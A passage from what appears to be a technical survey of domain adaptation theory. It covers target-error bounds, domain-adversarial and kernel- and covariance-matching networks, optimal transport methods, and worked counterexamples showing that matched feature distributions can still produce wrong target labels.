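where n is the number of labelled training examples. With two directions and λ = 1 for both, the bound is 2/n. If one of them drops to 0.01, because the source rarely varies in that direction, the bound becomes 101/n, and the same guarantee takes about fifty times as many examples. No term in the bound measures the distance between the domains as such. If the perfect-transfer condition holds, the excess error goes to zero as n grows, even for domains that a domain classifier could tell apart at a glance.

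In experiments with four types of product, the method clearly beat source-only training on the eight source–target pairs with little shared vocabulary. On average, 9.5% of the learned predictor's squared weight was on features absent from the source. In part-of-speech tagging, that share was 32%.

The two-feature example violates the first assumption, since the best weight on b is positive in the source and negative in the target. Blitzer and colleagues tested the assumption on their own data by comparing a predictor trained on both domains with one trained on a single domain. On book reviews, the joint predictor had a mean squared error of 1.38 stars squared, against 1.35 for one trained on books alone. For part-of-speech tagging on the *Wall Street Journal*, the joint error was 4.2%, against 3.7%. A single good predictor therefore seems to exist for each of these pairs of domains, but the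 test required labels from both domains.

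## Neural networks trained to make the domains indistinguishable

Blitzer, Foster and Kakade assumed that one predictor is right in both domains. To justify training neural networks for adaptation, researchers often cite a theorem with a weaker requirement, that some classifier be fairly good in both. They train the network to reduce the source error and the difference between the domains, and they assume that such a classifier exists.

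### A bound on the target error

Let H be the set of classifiers that a learner can choose from, for example all linear ones. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove that every classifier h in H satisfies

errorₜ(h) ≤ errorₛ(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

The *joint error* λ is the smallest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in H can reach. The *divergence* between the domains is

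d(S, T) = 2 · max over h, h′ in H of | Pₛ(h(x) ≠ h′(x)) − Pₜ(h(x) ≠ h′(x)) |.

Two classifiers may disagree more often in one domain than in the other. The divergence is twice the largest difference between the source and target disagreement rates for any pair of classifiers. It doesn't involve labels, so unlabelled data are enough to estimate it.

The proof is short. Let h* be the classifier that attains λ. Then

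errorₜ(h) ≤ errorₜ(h*) + Pₜ(h ≠ h*)
≤ errorₜ(h*) + Pₛ(h ≠ h*) + ½ d(S, T)
≤ errorₜ(h*) + errorₛ(h*) + errorₛ(h) + ½ d(S, T).

The top line holds because whenever h is wrong about a target input, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. The middle line measures this disagreement on the source instead of the target, which changes it by at most half the divergence. The bottom line holds because when h and h* disagree about a source input, at least one of them is wrong. The source and target errors of h* add up to λ.

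In the two-feature example, let H contain the classifiers that use only one feature. The classifier on a has 10% error in each domain, and no other classifier in H has a lower combined error, so λ = 0.2. The classifiers on a and b disagree on 14% of source cases and 86% of target cases, so half the divergence is 0.72. For the classifier on b, the bound is 0.05 + 0.72 + 0.2 = 0.97, and its true target error is 0.95. For the classifier on a, the true target error is only 0.1, but the bound is 1.02, which is uninformative because error can't exceed 1.

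The earlier *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, by Ben-David and colleagues, used a simpler divergence, which compares how often a single classifier outputs 1 in each domain. Both a and b are fair coins in both domains, so this divergence is 0 here, and the formula would wrongly limit the target error of b to 0.25. The later version corrects this by comparing how often pairs of classifiers disagree in each domain.

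The theorem doesn't require covariate shift. If the relation between inputs and labels changes, λ absorbs the change, but estimating λ takes target labels.

### Estimating the divergence with a domain classifier

Suppose a domain classifier outputs "target" for the inputs in some set A and "source" for all others. On an equal mixture of source and target inputs, its error is

e = ½ [ Pₛ(A) + 1 − Pₜ(A) ], so Pₜ(A) − Pₛ(A) = 1 − 2e.

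The smaller the error, the larger the gap between the two probabilities. If the domain classifier can use exactly the sets on which two classifiers in H disagree, then d(S, T) = 2(1 − 2e), where e is the error of the best domain classifier. In the two-feature example, the best domain classifier outputs "target" when a and b disagree. It is wrong 14% of the time, so the divergence is 1.44, twice the gap of 0.72 above.

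The distances in the part-of-speech experiment come from the same conversion. The distance of 1.796 on the original features means that a domain classifier was wrong 5% of the time. Half of that distance is about 0.9, so the bound allowed almost any target error, while the tagger mislabelled 25.3% of words.

With finite samples there is a further term. For m unlabelled examples from each domain, it is

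4 √( (2D · log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m ),

where D is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible H is, and 1 − δ is the probability with which the bound holds. With D = 10, 100,000 examples and 95% confidence, the term is about 0.2. With D and m both equal to a million, it is over 20, which is useless as a limit on a probability. For large networks, then, the theorem is a guide to what training should reduce and gives no usable guarantee.

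Ben-David and colleagues note that approximating the lowest possible error of a domain classifier is NP-hard even for linear classifiers, so they train an ordinary classifier and use its error instead. If that classifier misses a difference between the domains, the estimated distance between them is too low.

### From the bound to a training objective

For a fixed representation φ, the theorem applies to classifiers on φ(x). Ben-David and colleagues assume that λ is small for any reasonable φ. The source error and the divergence then remain, and both depend on φ. They suggested learning a representation that directly minimises a combination of the two, instead of choosing one by heuristics. Johansson and colleagues write the resulting objective, which many later methods share, as

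source error + α · distance between the distributions of φ(x),

minimised over both φ and the classifier. The weight α sets how much source accuracy to give up for a closer match. (Many papers call this weight λ, which here always means the joint error.) The theorem holds for a φ chosen in advance, though, and as training changes φ it can also raise λ, which nothing in the objective measures.

### The domain-adversarial network

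Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, put this objective into a neural network with three parts:

- an *encoder*, which is the representation φ and is the same for both domains;
- a *label head*, which predicts the label from φ(x);
- a *domain head*, which predicts from φ(x) whether x came from the source or the target.

Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, extended the work and named the design DANN, for domain-adversarial neural network. Its objective is

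E = (label loss) − α · (domain loss).

The label loss is the average of −log(probability of the correct label) over the source examples. The domain loss is the average of −log(probability of the correct domain) over the source examples plus the same average over the target examples. The goal of training is a saddle point of E, where the encoder and the label head minimise E and the domain head maximises it by minimising the domain loss.

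One training step goes as follows.

1. Draw a batch of inputs, half from the source and half from the target. Ganin and Lempitsky used batches of 128.
2. Pass all of them through the encoder. Pass the source features through the label head, and all the features through the domain head.
3. Compute both losses and their gradients.
4. Change the label head's parameters to reduce the label loss.
5. Change the domain head's parameters to reduce the domain loss.
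6. Change the encoder's parameters to reduce the label loss and *increase* the domain loss, with the domain part multiplied by α.

Standard software moves every parameter in the direction that reduces the loss, but the encoder has to increase the domain loss. Ganin and Lempitsky therefore insert a *gradient reversal layer* between the encoder and the domain head. It leaves its input unchanged in the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −α in the backward pass. The layer has no parameters to learn, and the rest of the network trains as usual.

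Suppose the encoder outputs a single number z, and the domain head gives the probability of "target" as 1/(1 + e^(−uz)), with u = 1. A target input with z = 2 gets probability 0.88. The gradient of the loss with respect to u is −0.24, so with a learning rate of 0.1, u rises to 1.024, which slightly increases the probability for this input. The gradient with respect to z is −0.12. Reversing this gradient makes the encoder lower z towards 0, where the domain head gives each domain probability 0.5. Without the reversal, the encoder would raise z and make the domains easier to tell apart.

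The domain head has to keep learning. If u stayed at 1, the encoder could increase the domain loss without limit by moving target features to large negative values and source features to large positive ones. The domain head would then be wrong every time, but the domains would be no closer together. A domain head that kept learning would reverse the sign of u.

At the start of training, the domain head's output is mostly noise. Ganin and Lempitsky therefore increase α gradually from 0, using α = 2/(1 + e^(−10p)) − 1, where p is the fraction of training completed. α reaches 0.46 after a tenth of training and 0.99 halfway through. The domain head is not needed after training.

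The two-feature example shows the effect of α. For four choices of φ, the table gives the lowest loss that each of the two heads can reach and the resulting value of E, which the encoder is trained to minimise.

| Features kept | Label loss | Domain loss | E at α = 0.1 | E at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 0.12 | 0.81 | 0.04 | −0.69 |
| a | 0.33 | 1.39 | 0.19 | −1.06 |
| b | 0.20 | 1.39 | 0.06 | −1.19 |
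| none (constant φ) | 0.69 | 1.39 | 0.55 | −0.69 |

Below α ≈ 0.14, keeping both features is best, as in source-only training. Above that value, keeping only b is best. Keeping only a is never best, because a and b have the same domain loss and b has the lower label loss.

These figures assume that the domain head can represent any function of the features. A logistic regression on a and b would find no difference between the domains even with both features kept, because each feature has the same mean in both domains and only the agreement between a and b has changed. Ganin and Lempitsky point out that, for the divergence in the theorem, the domain head should be able to represent the disagreement between any two label heads, for instance by containing two copies of the label head and some layers that compare them. In their experiments they used two or three ordinary layers, a choice they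 called somewhat arbitrary.

Ganin and colleagues tested the idea on two interlocking half-moons, one for each class, with the target data rotated by 35 degrees. A network with 15 hidden units misclassified some target points, while the same network with gradient reversal classified every source and target point correctly. Both networks had a domain head, but its gradient didn't reach the hidden layer in the ordinary network, so the reversed gradient accounts for the difference. As with the rotated clusters under Subspace Alignment, rotating the target by a further half-turn would have left the unlabelled data unchanged and made every prediction wrong.

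Ganin and Lempitsky trained on plain MNIST digits and tested on the same digits blended into colour photographs. Adaptation raised accuracy from 57.5% to 81.5%. Adaptation from MNIST to photographed house numbers failed, and they suggest this was because a network trained only on MNIST gave the two domains clearly separate features.

### Matching kernel averages in several layers

A domain head is only one way to measure the distance. Long, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Transferable Features with Deep Adaptation Networks*, use the maximum mean discrepancy, the distance between average kernel features that Transfer Component Analysis also relies on. Their objective is

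label loss + α · Σ MMD²(source, target), summed over several layers.

Long and colleagues start from AlexNet, an image classifier with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, already trained on ImageNet. They freeze the first three layers, fine-tune the next two on the source labels, and apply the MMD penalty to the last three, because earlier work had found that the first layers compute general features and the last ones are specific to the training task.

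The usual MMD estimate compares every pair of examples, which is slow and doesn't fit training in small batches. They use a cheaper one. It takes two source examples x₁, x₂ and two target examples z₁, z₂ at a time, computes

k(x₁, x₂) + k(z₁, z₂) − k(x₁, z₂) − k(x₂, z₁),

and averages the result over such groups of four. The cost grows in proportion to the number of examples instead of its square. The kernel k is a weighted sum of several kernels, with weights chosen to make differences between the domains easier to detect.

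Long and colleagues argue that matching the output layer as well as the hidden ones deals with differences between the domains in how labels depend on inputs. But the output layer contains predicted labels rather than true ones, so if the network predicts "mug" equally often in both domains, the penalty there can be small even when half of the predictions in the target domain are wrong.

### Matching covariances

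CORAL, short for correlation alignment, is simpler. Sun, Feng and Saenko (2015), in *Return of Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation*, compute the covariance matrices Σₛ and Σₜ of the source and target features, and replace each source feature vector x by

x Σₛ^(−1/2) Σₜ^(1/2).

The first matrix "whitens" the source data, which removes the correlations and gives every direction a variance of 1. The second gives the data the target's covariance. A classifier trained on the transformed source data then applies directly to the target. In practice, the method adds the identity matrix to both covariances to keep the computation stable. It takes four lines of code and has no subspace dimension to choose.

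In the two-feature example, CORAL matches the source and target covariances exactly, which Subspace Distribution Alignment could not do. With the features coded as −1 and 1, the correlation between a and b is 0.72 in the source and −0.72 in the target. CORAL multiplies source points at which the features agree by about 0.40 and those at which they disagree by about 2.48. This doesn't change the sign of either feature at any point, so b still predicts the label best in the transformed source data, and a classifier that follows b is still wrong on 95% of target cases.

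CORAL transforms only the source, so it has no single φ, and it works on features that are already fixed. Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, turn it into a loss for training the network itself:

(1/4d²) · ‖Σₛ − Σₜ‖²,

the sum of squared differences between the entries of the two covariance matrices, scaled by the number of features d. One encoder now serves both domains. The covariances come from the current batch, and no second network has to keep up with the encoder. They warn that this loss on its own could lead the network to map all the data to a single point. They therefore add it to the label loss and choose its weight so that the two are about equal at the end of training. In one test on office photographs, training without the covariance loss left a covariance distance at least a hundred times as large as training with it. Fine-tuning on source labels alone can thus drive the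 domains apart.

### Matching by transport cost

Optimal transport measures the distance between two sets of points by the cheapest way to move one onto the other. *DeepJDOT* uses a cost that includes labels. For a source example xᵢ with label yᵢ and a target example zⱼ, Damodaran, Kellenberger and colleagues (2018), in *DeepJDOT*, define the cost as

cᵢⱼ = α ‖φ(xᵢ) − φ(zⱼ)‖² + β · loss(yᵢ, predicted label of zⱼ).

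Each batch takes two steps. With the network fixed, a linear program finds the plan γ that minimises Σ γᵢⱼcᵢⱼ, where γᵢⱼ is the share of source example i that goes to target example j. Then, with γ fixed, a gradient step updates the encoder and the classifier to reduce this sum plus the ordinary label loss on the source. This brings the features of matched examples closer together and makes the classifier more likely to give each target example the label of the source example it is matched with.

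Suppose a batch has a source mug, a source lamp and two target images. In feature space, the mug is slightly closer to target image 1 (squared distance 1.0, against 1.2 for image 2) and the lamp is slightly closer to image 2 (again 1.0 against 1.2). But the classifier gives image 1 a 90% probability of being a lamp and image 2 a 90% probability of being a mug. With α = β = 1 and the logarithmic loss, the squared distances and losses add up to 2.0 + 4.6 = 6.6 if each object is paired with its closer image, and 2.4 + 0.2 = 2.6 if the pairs are swapped. The plan therefore pairs the mug with image 2 and the lamp with image 1, in line with the classifier's predictions. The gradient step then strengthens those predictions, which helps if they were right but makes the network more confident in its mistakes if they were wrong.

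The method extends *Joint Distribution Optimal Transportation for Domain Adaptation* (2017), which assumes that some map carries the source's joint distribution of inputs and labels to the target's. The earlier method measured distances between raw inputs and needed a single transport plan for the whole dataset. The size of that plan grows with the product of the two sample sizes. Computing a plan for each batch avoids this growth, but Damodaran and colleagues acknowledge that it can connect examples that a plan for the full data would not.

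### Matching features together with predicted labels

A domain head that receives only features may fail to detect a match between the wrong groups, such as target lamps aligned with source mugs. Long, Cao and colleagues (2017) try to prevent this with CDAN, the conditional domain-adversarial network, in *Conditional Adversarial Domain Adaptation*. Its domain head receives the outer product of the feature vector and the vector of predicted class probabilities, which contains every feature multiplied by every probability. If the network assigns probability 1 to "mug", the features appear in the "mug" column and all other columns are zero, so the domain head can compare source and target images that are both predicted to be mugs.

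With 256 features and 31 classes, the outer product has 7,936 entries. Above 4,096 entries, Long and colleagues use random projections that approximately preserve its inner products. A variant of the method gives examples with confident predictions more weight in the domain loss. The weight is 1 + e^(−H), where H is the entropy of the predicted probabilities, so it is 2 for a certain prediction and 1.03 for one spread evenly over 31 classes.

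The predicted probabilities are a function of the features, so the domain head could have computed them itself. *Robust Domain Adaptation* (2020) shows that if the label head is the same function in both domains and the domain heads can represent any function, CDAN's domain term equals DANN's for every φ. Any advantage of CDAN must therefore come from the limits of real domain heads and from how training proceeds. The experiments fit this explanation. CDAN did better than DANN on office photographs (86.6% against 82.2%), but appending the probabilities to the features, which supplies the same information in another form, was unsuccessful.

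### What a nonlinear encoder gains and what it gives up

A linear projection can only discard directions. Suppose the points of one class lie at distance 1 from the origin and those of the other at distance 3. All the source points are to the right of the vertical axis, and the target is their mirror image on the left. The projection onto the vertical axis is the only one-dimensional linear projection that makes the domains match. It satisfies both halves of the subspace assumption, but it mixes the classes, because many points at distance 3 have the same height as points at distance 1. The nonlinear function φ(x) = distance from the origin also satisfies both halves, and it separates the classes perfectly. Such cases are common in images. For example, a linear map can't remove the background of a photograph, because no fixed set of pixel directions holds it.

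The same flexibility makes it easy to match the domains while pairing the wrong classes. Suppose there are ten equally common classes, and the source and target inputs look different enough that a single encoder can treat the two domains differently. It could send each source class to its own point, and send the target classes to the same ten points in any of 10! = 3,628,800 orders. In every order, the feature distributions are identical, the source error is zero and the best domain head can only guess, but only one order gives every target class its correct label.

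A linear map has far less of this freedom. Even so, exact matching in the two-feature example left two possible directions and did not determine which one to use. A sufficiently flexible encoder can make almost any two distributions match, so a successful match is only weak evidence about the label relation.

The encoder has to give the same features to any input that occurs in both domains, which rules out some of the wrong matches. But adaptation is most useful when the domains have little overlap. A good outcome then depends on which of the remaining matches training finds. An encoder that starts from ImageNet features and keeps its early layers frozen, as in Deep Adaptation Networks, probably begins with target mugs closer to source mugs than to source lamps. Small training steps may preserve that, although the objective doesn't enforce it.

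The domains also may not have matched at all. Long and colleagues point out in the CDAN paper that two distributions can differ even when the domain head cannot distinguish them at all. The logistic regression above is a small example, since it could not detect that a and b had stopped agreeing.

### Changes to the objective in 2025 and 2026

Recent applications still use the original objectives. *Unsupervised domain adaptation for radioisotope identification in gamma spectroscopy* (2026) uses DANN with gradient reversal, and *Device Invariance using Domain Adaptation on Acoustic Scene Classification* (2026) applies CDAN to sound recordings from different devices.

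Some papers simplify the objective. *Return of Frustratingly Easy Unsupervised Video Domain Adaptation* (2026) cites the theory of Ben-David and colleagues as a reason to keep only two losses, one for the source labels and one for the domain classifier. This leaves a single weight to tune, so tuning takes fewer training runs. The method also uses *pseudo-labels*, which are target labels predicted by the network from the previous pass over the data.

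Other papers question how much of the two domains should match. *Self-Paced Collaborative and Adversarial Network for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) argues that training for invariance can lose domain-specific features that are useful for classification. It adds a "collaborative" part that learns these features alongside the invariant ones. This departs from the subspace assumption, under which the classifier uses only what the domains share. *Deep Joint Distribution Optimal Transport for Universal Domain Adaptation on Time Series* (2025) extends DeepJDOT, which assumes that both domains have the same classes, to *universal* adaptation, where the sets of classes may differ.

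*Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) examines the effect of smoothing the adversarial loss. Smoothing a loss means steering training towards parameters where small changes hardly affect the loss, which often helps a classifier generalise. Smoothing the adversarial loss, however, made the domain head less accurate, so it gave a poorer estimate of the divergence. Accuracy when adapting from artistic images to clip art fell as the smoothing increased.

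*Joint Contrastive-Adversarial Representation Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* departs further from DANN, because it trains φ without source labels. Its objective for φ is

(contrastive loss) − α · (domain loss).

A *contrastive loss* is low when φ gives similar features to paired inputs, such as two altered versions of the same image, and different features to unpaired ones. It replaces DANN's label loss as the term that stops φ from discarding everything. In the two-feature example, the choice of pairs, rather than the source labels, therefore determines which feature the encoder keeps. If paired versions of an input always share a but often differ in b, the loss is lower when φ keeps a. For coloured digits, one could create such pairs by changing the ink colour at random, which again requires knowing beforehand that colour is irrelevant.

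## How matched features can still carry different labels

The networks in the previous section reduce the source error and the distance between the feature distributions. Two papers from 2019 show with small examples that both can reach zero while the target error is 100%. The wrong feature also matched across domains in the two-feature example, but there the probability of a label given the input had changed between the domains. In the 2019 examples, each input has the same single label in both domains, so covariate shift holds, and one classifier labels every input correctly.

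### Two intervals aligned the wrong way round

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which each input is a single number. Source inputs are uniform on (−1, 0), with label 1 above −1/2 and label 0 below. Target inputs are uniform on (1, 2), with label 1 below 3/2 and label 0 above. A classifier that outputs 1 between −1/2 and 3/2, and 0 elsewhere, makes no mistakes in either domain.

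Now let φ(x) = x + 1 for x ≤ 0 and φ(x) = x − 1 for x > 0. This slides the source to the right and the target to the left, so that both are uniform on (0, 1), and a domain classifier can only guess. But the label-1 half of the source now lies above 1/2, and the label-1 half of the target lies below it. For example, the source input −0.2 (label 1) and the target input 1.8 (label 0) both land on 0.8. Whatever a classifier outputs at 0.8 is right in one domain and wrong in the other. The same is true at every other point, so for every classifier g on φ(x),

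errorₛ(g) + errorₜ(g) = 1.

A classifier with 10% source error has 90% target error. Training on the source labels lowers the source error towards 0% and therefore raises the target error towards 100%.

The example does have a good representation, φ(x), the distance from x to the point 1/2. In both domains this distance is uniform on (1/2, 3/2), and the label is 1 exactly when the distance is below 1, so the full subspace assumption holds for φ. But φ and the sliding map have the same training objective value, because both have zero source error and perfectly matched features.

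### Two projections that look equally good

Johansson and colleagues give a simpler example than the sliding map, which cuts the number line in two and may seem contrived. Their map only picks one of two coordinates. Inputs are points (x₁, x₂) in a square, with both coordinates between −1 and 1, and the label is 1 if x₂ > 0 and 0 otherwise. Source points are uniform over the upper-left and lower-right quadrants, and target points are uniform over the other two.

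In the source, points with label 1 are at the upper left (x₁ < 0, x₂ > 0) and points with label 0 are at the lower right (x₁ > 0, x₂ < 0). So "output 1 if x₁ < 0" and "output 1 if x₂ > 0" both have zero source error. Each coordinate on its own is uniform on (−1, 1) in both domains, so projecting onto either one also matches the features perfectly.

On the target, the classifier on x₂ makes no mistakes. The classifier on x₁ gets every point wrong, because the target's label-1 points are at the upper right, where x₁ is positive. (The paper prints "output 1 if z > 0" as the classifier for both projections, which is a slip. On x₁, that rule gets every source point wrong.)

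### Why no algorithm can choose between them

Suppose the label had been 1 when x₁ < 0 instead. Every labelled source point would keep its label, and the unlabelled target points would look the same. But x₁ would now be the right projection, and a classifier on x₂ would get every target point wrong. Covariate shift and the subspace assumption hold under both labellings, but with a different projection for each labelling.

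Any algorithm receives the same data under both labellings, so it makes the same predictions. Each prediction on a target point is right under exactly one labelling, so the algorithm's two target errors add up to 1. Collecting more data doesn't help, because this holds even when the source distribution and the target inputs are fully known.

Johansson and colleagues adapt a general principle from work on causal inference: target labels are *not identifiable* if two hypotheses both fit the source data, the target inputs and all the assumptions but predict different labels in the target. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a version for a part A of the input space where nothing constrains the target labels. Two target problems can then agree on everything observed in the source and disagree on A, so an algorithm's errors on the two problems add up to at least the share of target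 inputs in A. If that share is 30%, the algorithm has at least 15% error on one of them.

### How choosing φ raises the joint error

These examples are consistent with Ben-David and colleagues' theorem, which bounds the target error by the source error plus half the divergence plus the joint error λ. The sliding map raises λ from 0 to 1.

Johansson and colleagues show that fixing φ can lower the divergence but never λ, compared with their values over the full class of classifiers. Let H be all the classifiers that a network could represent with any φ, and let H_φ be the subset that uses one particular φ. The divergence is a maximum over pairs of classifiers, so it can't be larger over H_φ than over H. λ is a minimum over classifiers, so it can't be smaller over H_φ. Training that minimises the source error and the divergence may therefore not reduce the bound at all, because λ may increase.

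The interval example shows this numerically. The table gives the target error of classifiers that output 1 on a single interval and 0 elsewhere and have zero source error.

| Representation | Half the divergence | λ | Bound on target error | Actual target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x itself | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 to 0.5 |
| sliding map | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| distance from 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sliding map leaves the bound at 1 but moves the whole amount from the divergence, which can be estimated from unlabelled data, to λ, which can't. On the raw inputs, an interval that fits the source must start at −1/2 and reach at least to 0. The source data don't determine where it ends, but its target error is at most 50% for any endpoint. The sliding map raises the target error to 100%, a case of negative transfer in which both training losses look perfect.

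An experiment by Johansson and colleagues suggests that something similar happens in real networks. They trained domain-adversarial networks on MNIST digits, with a target domain from which they removed more and more digit classes. DANN's target error rose. They then froze φ and retrained only the final classifier, this time on target labels, and its accuracy came close to that of a network trained entirely on target labels. So φ still contained the information needed to classify the target, but the classifier learned from the source used it wrongly. (This doesn't measure λ itself, which requires one classifier for both domains.)

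### Merging inputs can change the label relation

The label relation can change even under covariate shift, because it averages P(y | x) over the inputs that φ merges. For a feature value z in the target,

Pₜ(y | z) = Σ P(y | x) · Pₜ(x) / Σ Pₜ(x), with both sums over the x for which φ(x) = z.

The source version has Pₛ(x) in place of Pₜ(x), so the weights can differ even though P(y | x) doesn't.

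Suppose φ maps two inputs, u and v, to the same feature value z, and the probability of label 1 is 0.9 for u and 0.2 for v. If the source produces u three times as often as v, then Pₛ(y = 1 | z) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.725. If the target reverses these proportions, then Pₜ(y = 1 | z) = 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.375. The best prediction at z is 1 in the source and 0 in the target, even though each input has the same label probabilities in both domains. If the total probability of u and v is also the same in both domains, the features match at z.

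The interval example is the extreme case because the two averages have no input in common. Each z in (0, 1) comes from one source input, z − 1, and one target input, z + 1.

An invertible φ avoids the problem, but it is enough for all the inputs that φ merges to have the same P(y | x), because the weights then make no difference. The distance from 1/2 meets this condition, since the two inputs at any given distance have the same label.

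### A bound that includes the label relation

Zhao and colleagues replace λ with a term that compares the labels directly. Let fₛ(x) and fₜ(x) be the probabilities of label 1 in the source and the target. Their bound is

errorₜ(h) ≤ errorₛ(h) + d̃(S, T) + min { Eₛ|fₛ − fₜ|, Eₜ|fₛ − fₜ| },

where d̃ is the largest difference between the source and target probabilities of any set on which two functions in H differ by more than some threshold. It takes the place of half the divergence. The proof has two steps:

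Eₜ|h − fₜ| ≤ Eₛ|h − fₜ| + d̃(S, T)
≤ Eₛ|h − fₛ| + Eₛ|fₛ − fₜ| + d̃(S, T).

The first step measures the classifier's mistakes on source inputs instead of target inputs, and the second compares the classifier's predictions with the source's labels instead of the target's. Taking the steps in the opposite order gives the other expression in the minimum.

The theorem as printed allows any class H, but the first step requires H to contain fₜ, or fₛ if the steps are taken in the opposite order. Suppose H contains only "always 0" and "always 1", and the two domains share a labelling function that assigns label 1 to 10% of source inputs and 90% of target inputs. Then d̃ and the label term are both zero, so the theorem bounds the target error of "always 0" at 10%, but the actual error is 90%.

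The label term must be defined on the same space as the source error and the distance between distributions. Zhao and colleagues remark that the label term vanishes under covariate shift, so matching the distributions with a small source error is enough. This is true if the distributions of x match. But if a learned φ does the matching, fₛ and fₜ have to be the probabilities of label 1 given φ(x), and covariate shift on x doesn't make those equal. In the interval example, both domains follow the same labelling rule on x, so the label term on x is zero. The source error and distance on φ(x) are also zero, so adding the three would give a bound of 0 on a target error that is 1. On φ(x), fₛ is 1 above 1/2 and fₜ is 1 below it, so the label term is 1 and the bound equals the target error.

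The term has no definite value on the raw inputs, a problem that Chen and Xia point out. The source has no data in (1, 2), so the value depends on how fₛ is defined there. Zhao and colleagues let fₛ output 1 on the whole interval and get 1/2, but another choice gives 0.

### When the source covers the target

In both counterexamples, no input occurs in both domains. Suppose instead that the source covers the target, so that Pₜ(x) ≤ C · Pₛ(x) for every x and some constant C. Under covariate shift, any classifier h is wrong about a given input equally often in both domains, so

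errorₜ(h) ≤ C · errorₛ(h).

With C = 4 and a source error of 1%, the target error is at most 4%, even if the features don't match. But C can be enormous for high-dimensional inputs, or may not exist. Johansson and colleagues give the example of MNIST-M, whose images are digits blended into colour photographs and have no counterpart in plain MNIST.

They therefore propose to require that the source cover the target in feature space, without requiring equal distributions. Their bound on the target error has three parts:

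1. the source error, reweighted by Pₜ(z) / Pₛ(z) wherever the source density is at least some ε;
2. a penalty for the excess of target over source probability in regions where the source density is below ε;
3. the increase in error on the target features caused by the difference between the two label relations.

The first two parts can be estimated without target labels. They also construct one pair of domains in which the source covers the target completely, and another with a considerable gap in coverage. The maximum mean discrepancy is smaller for the second pair, even though adaptation is possible in general only for the first. Their own penalty is 0 for the first pair and 0.33 for the second. In the interval example, however, the first two parts are zero on φ(x) and the third is 1, so the error is again in the part that no one can observe.

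Overlap in the original inputs gives control over that third part. In their contrastive-adversarial paper, Jiao and colleagues had to assume that the label relation is equal. Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, derive it from three conditions:

- covariate shift holds;
- the ratio Pₜ(x) / Pₛ(x) lies between two positive constants;
- φ is *sufficient* in the source, meaning that once φ(x) is known, x says nothing more about the label.

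This is because sufficiency makes P(y | x) equal for all the source inputs that φ maps to the same features. Overlap means that these inputs include essentially all the target inputs, and covariate shift means that their labels follow the same probabilities in the target. Source labels are enough to test sufficiency, at least in principle, and unlabelled data are enough to look for overlap, but covariate shift has to be assumed.

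In the interval example, covariate shift holds, and the sliding map is sufficient in the source because it sends no two source points to the same value. In the quadrant example, covariate shift also holds, and x₁ is sufficient in the source because it predicts the source label perfectly. The only condition that fails in both examples is overlap.

Jiao and colleagues learn φ from source labels without making the features match. They then estimate Pₜ(φ(x)) / Pₛ(φ(x)) with a domain classifier and train a reweighted classifier on the features. Using d features instead of p inputs improves their bound on the excess loss. If all the functions have the same smoothness β, the bound shrinks roughly as n^(−β/(2β+d)) instead of n^(−β/(2β+p)). With β = 2, d = 5 and p = 100, halving the first bound takes about 23 times as much data, and halving the second takes 2⁵² times as much. These rates assume that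 the learned φ is exactly sufficient. On six datasets, the method had the highest average accuracy of four variants that differed in whether they learned a representation and how they weighted the data.

### Overlap makes matching harder

In *Domain Adaptation with Invariant Representation Learning* (2021), Stojanov, Li and colleagues pointed out a tension between overlap and matching. For any set B of feature values, let A be the set of inputs that φ maps into B. In each domain, B has the same probability as A, so the features can match only if Pₛ(A) = Pₜ(A).

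They conclude that one fixed encoder cannot match the domains in a region where both have data but with different probabilities. That is too strong, because the encoder can merge the region with inputs from elsewhere. In the two-feature example, all four inputs have different probabilities in the two domains, and an encoder that keeps only feature *a* still matches the domains. But matching such a region requires some merging, which can change how the features relate to the labels.

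Their remedy is to give the encoder a second input, θ, which depends on the domain, so the same x can have different features in the source and the target. This also helps if the same inputs have opposite labels in the two domains. With a fixed φ, any classifier's source and target errors on those inputs add up to at least 1. They consider θ less necessary for images, since something like daytime or night-time brightness already reveals the domain.

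An encoder that knows the domain has even more freedom to pair the wrong classes. Stojanov and colleagues therefore add a decoder, which reconstructs x from φ(x) and θ, and a penalty on how much θ changes the joint distribution of inputs and labels, which is meant to keep the domains as similar as possible. In the interval example, these additions don't determine which classes are paired. The encoder could shift the target to x − 1, which pairs the wrong halves, or reflect it to 2 − x, which pairs the right ones. The decoder can recover x in both cases. Reconstructed source inputs and their translations into the target also lie on separate intervals in both cases, so the divergence that the penalty is meant to limit is always at its maximum.

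The method did improve accuracy on real images. In the supplement to their paper, Stojanov and colleagues report that the full method averaged 90.7% on the ImageCLEF photographs, while versions with one or more parts removed averaged between 87.8% and 89.6%.

### When the classes cannot trade places

*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Transferable Components* (Mingming Gong et al., 2016) gives conditions under which matching the feature distributions across domains also matches the relation between features and labels, without assuming covariate shift. It covers problems where the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms. The method searches for *conditional invariant components*, which are features whose distribution within each class, P(φ(x) | y), is the same in both domains.

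Without target labels, it is only possible to match the overall distribution of φ(x). For two classes, let

Δ_c = Pₛ(y = c) · Pₛ(φ(x) | y = c) − Pₜ(y = c) · Pₜ(φ(x) | y = c).

Δ_c is the change in class c's contribution to the feature distribution between the two domains. If the features match, Δ₀ + Δ₁ = 0, so either both changes are zero and the label relation is the same in the two domains, or the changes are nonzero and cancel. They cancel in the interval example, where under the sliding map Δ₁ is 1 above z = 1/2 and −1 below it, and Δ₀ = −Δ₁.

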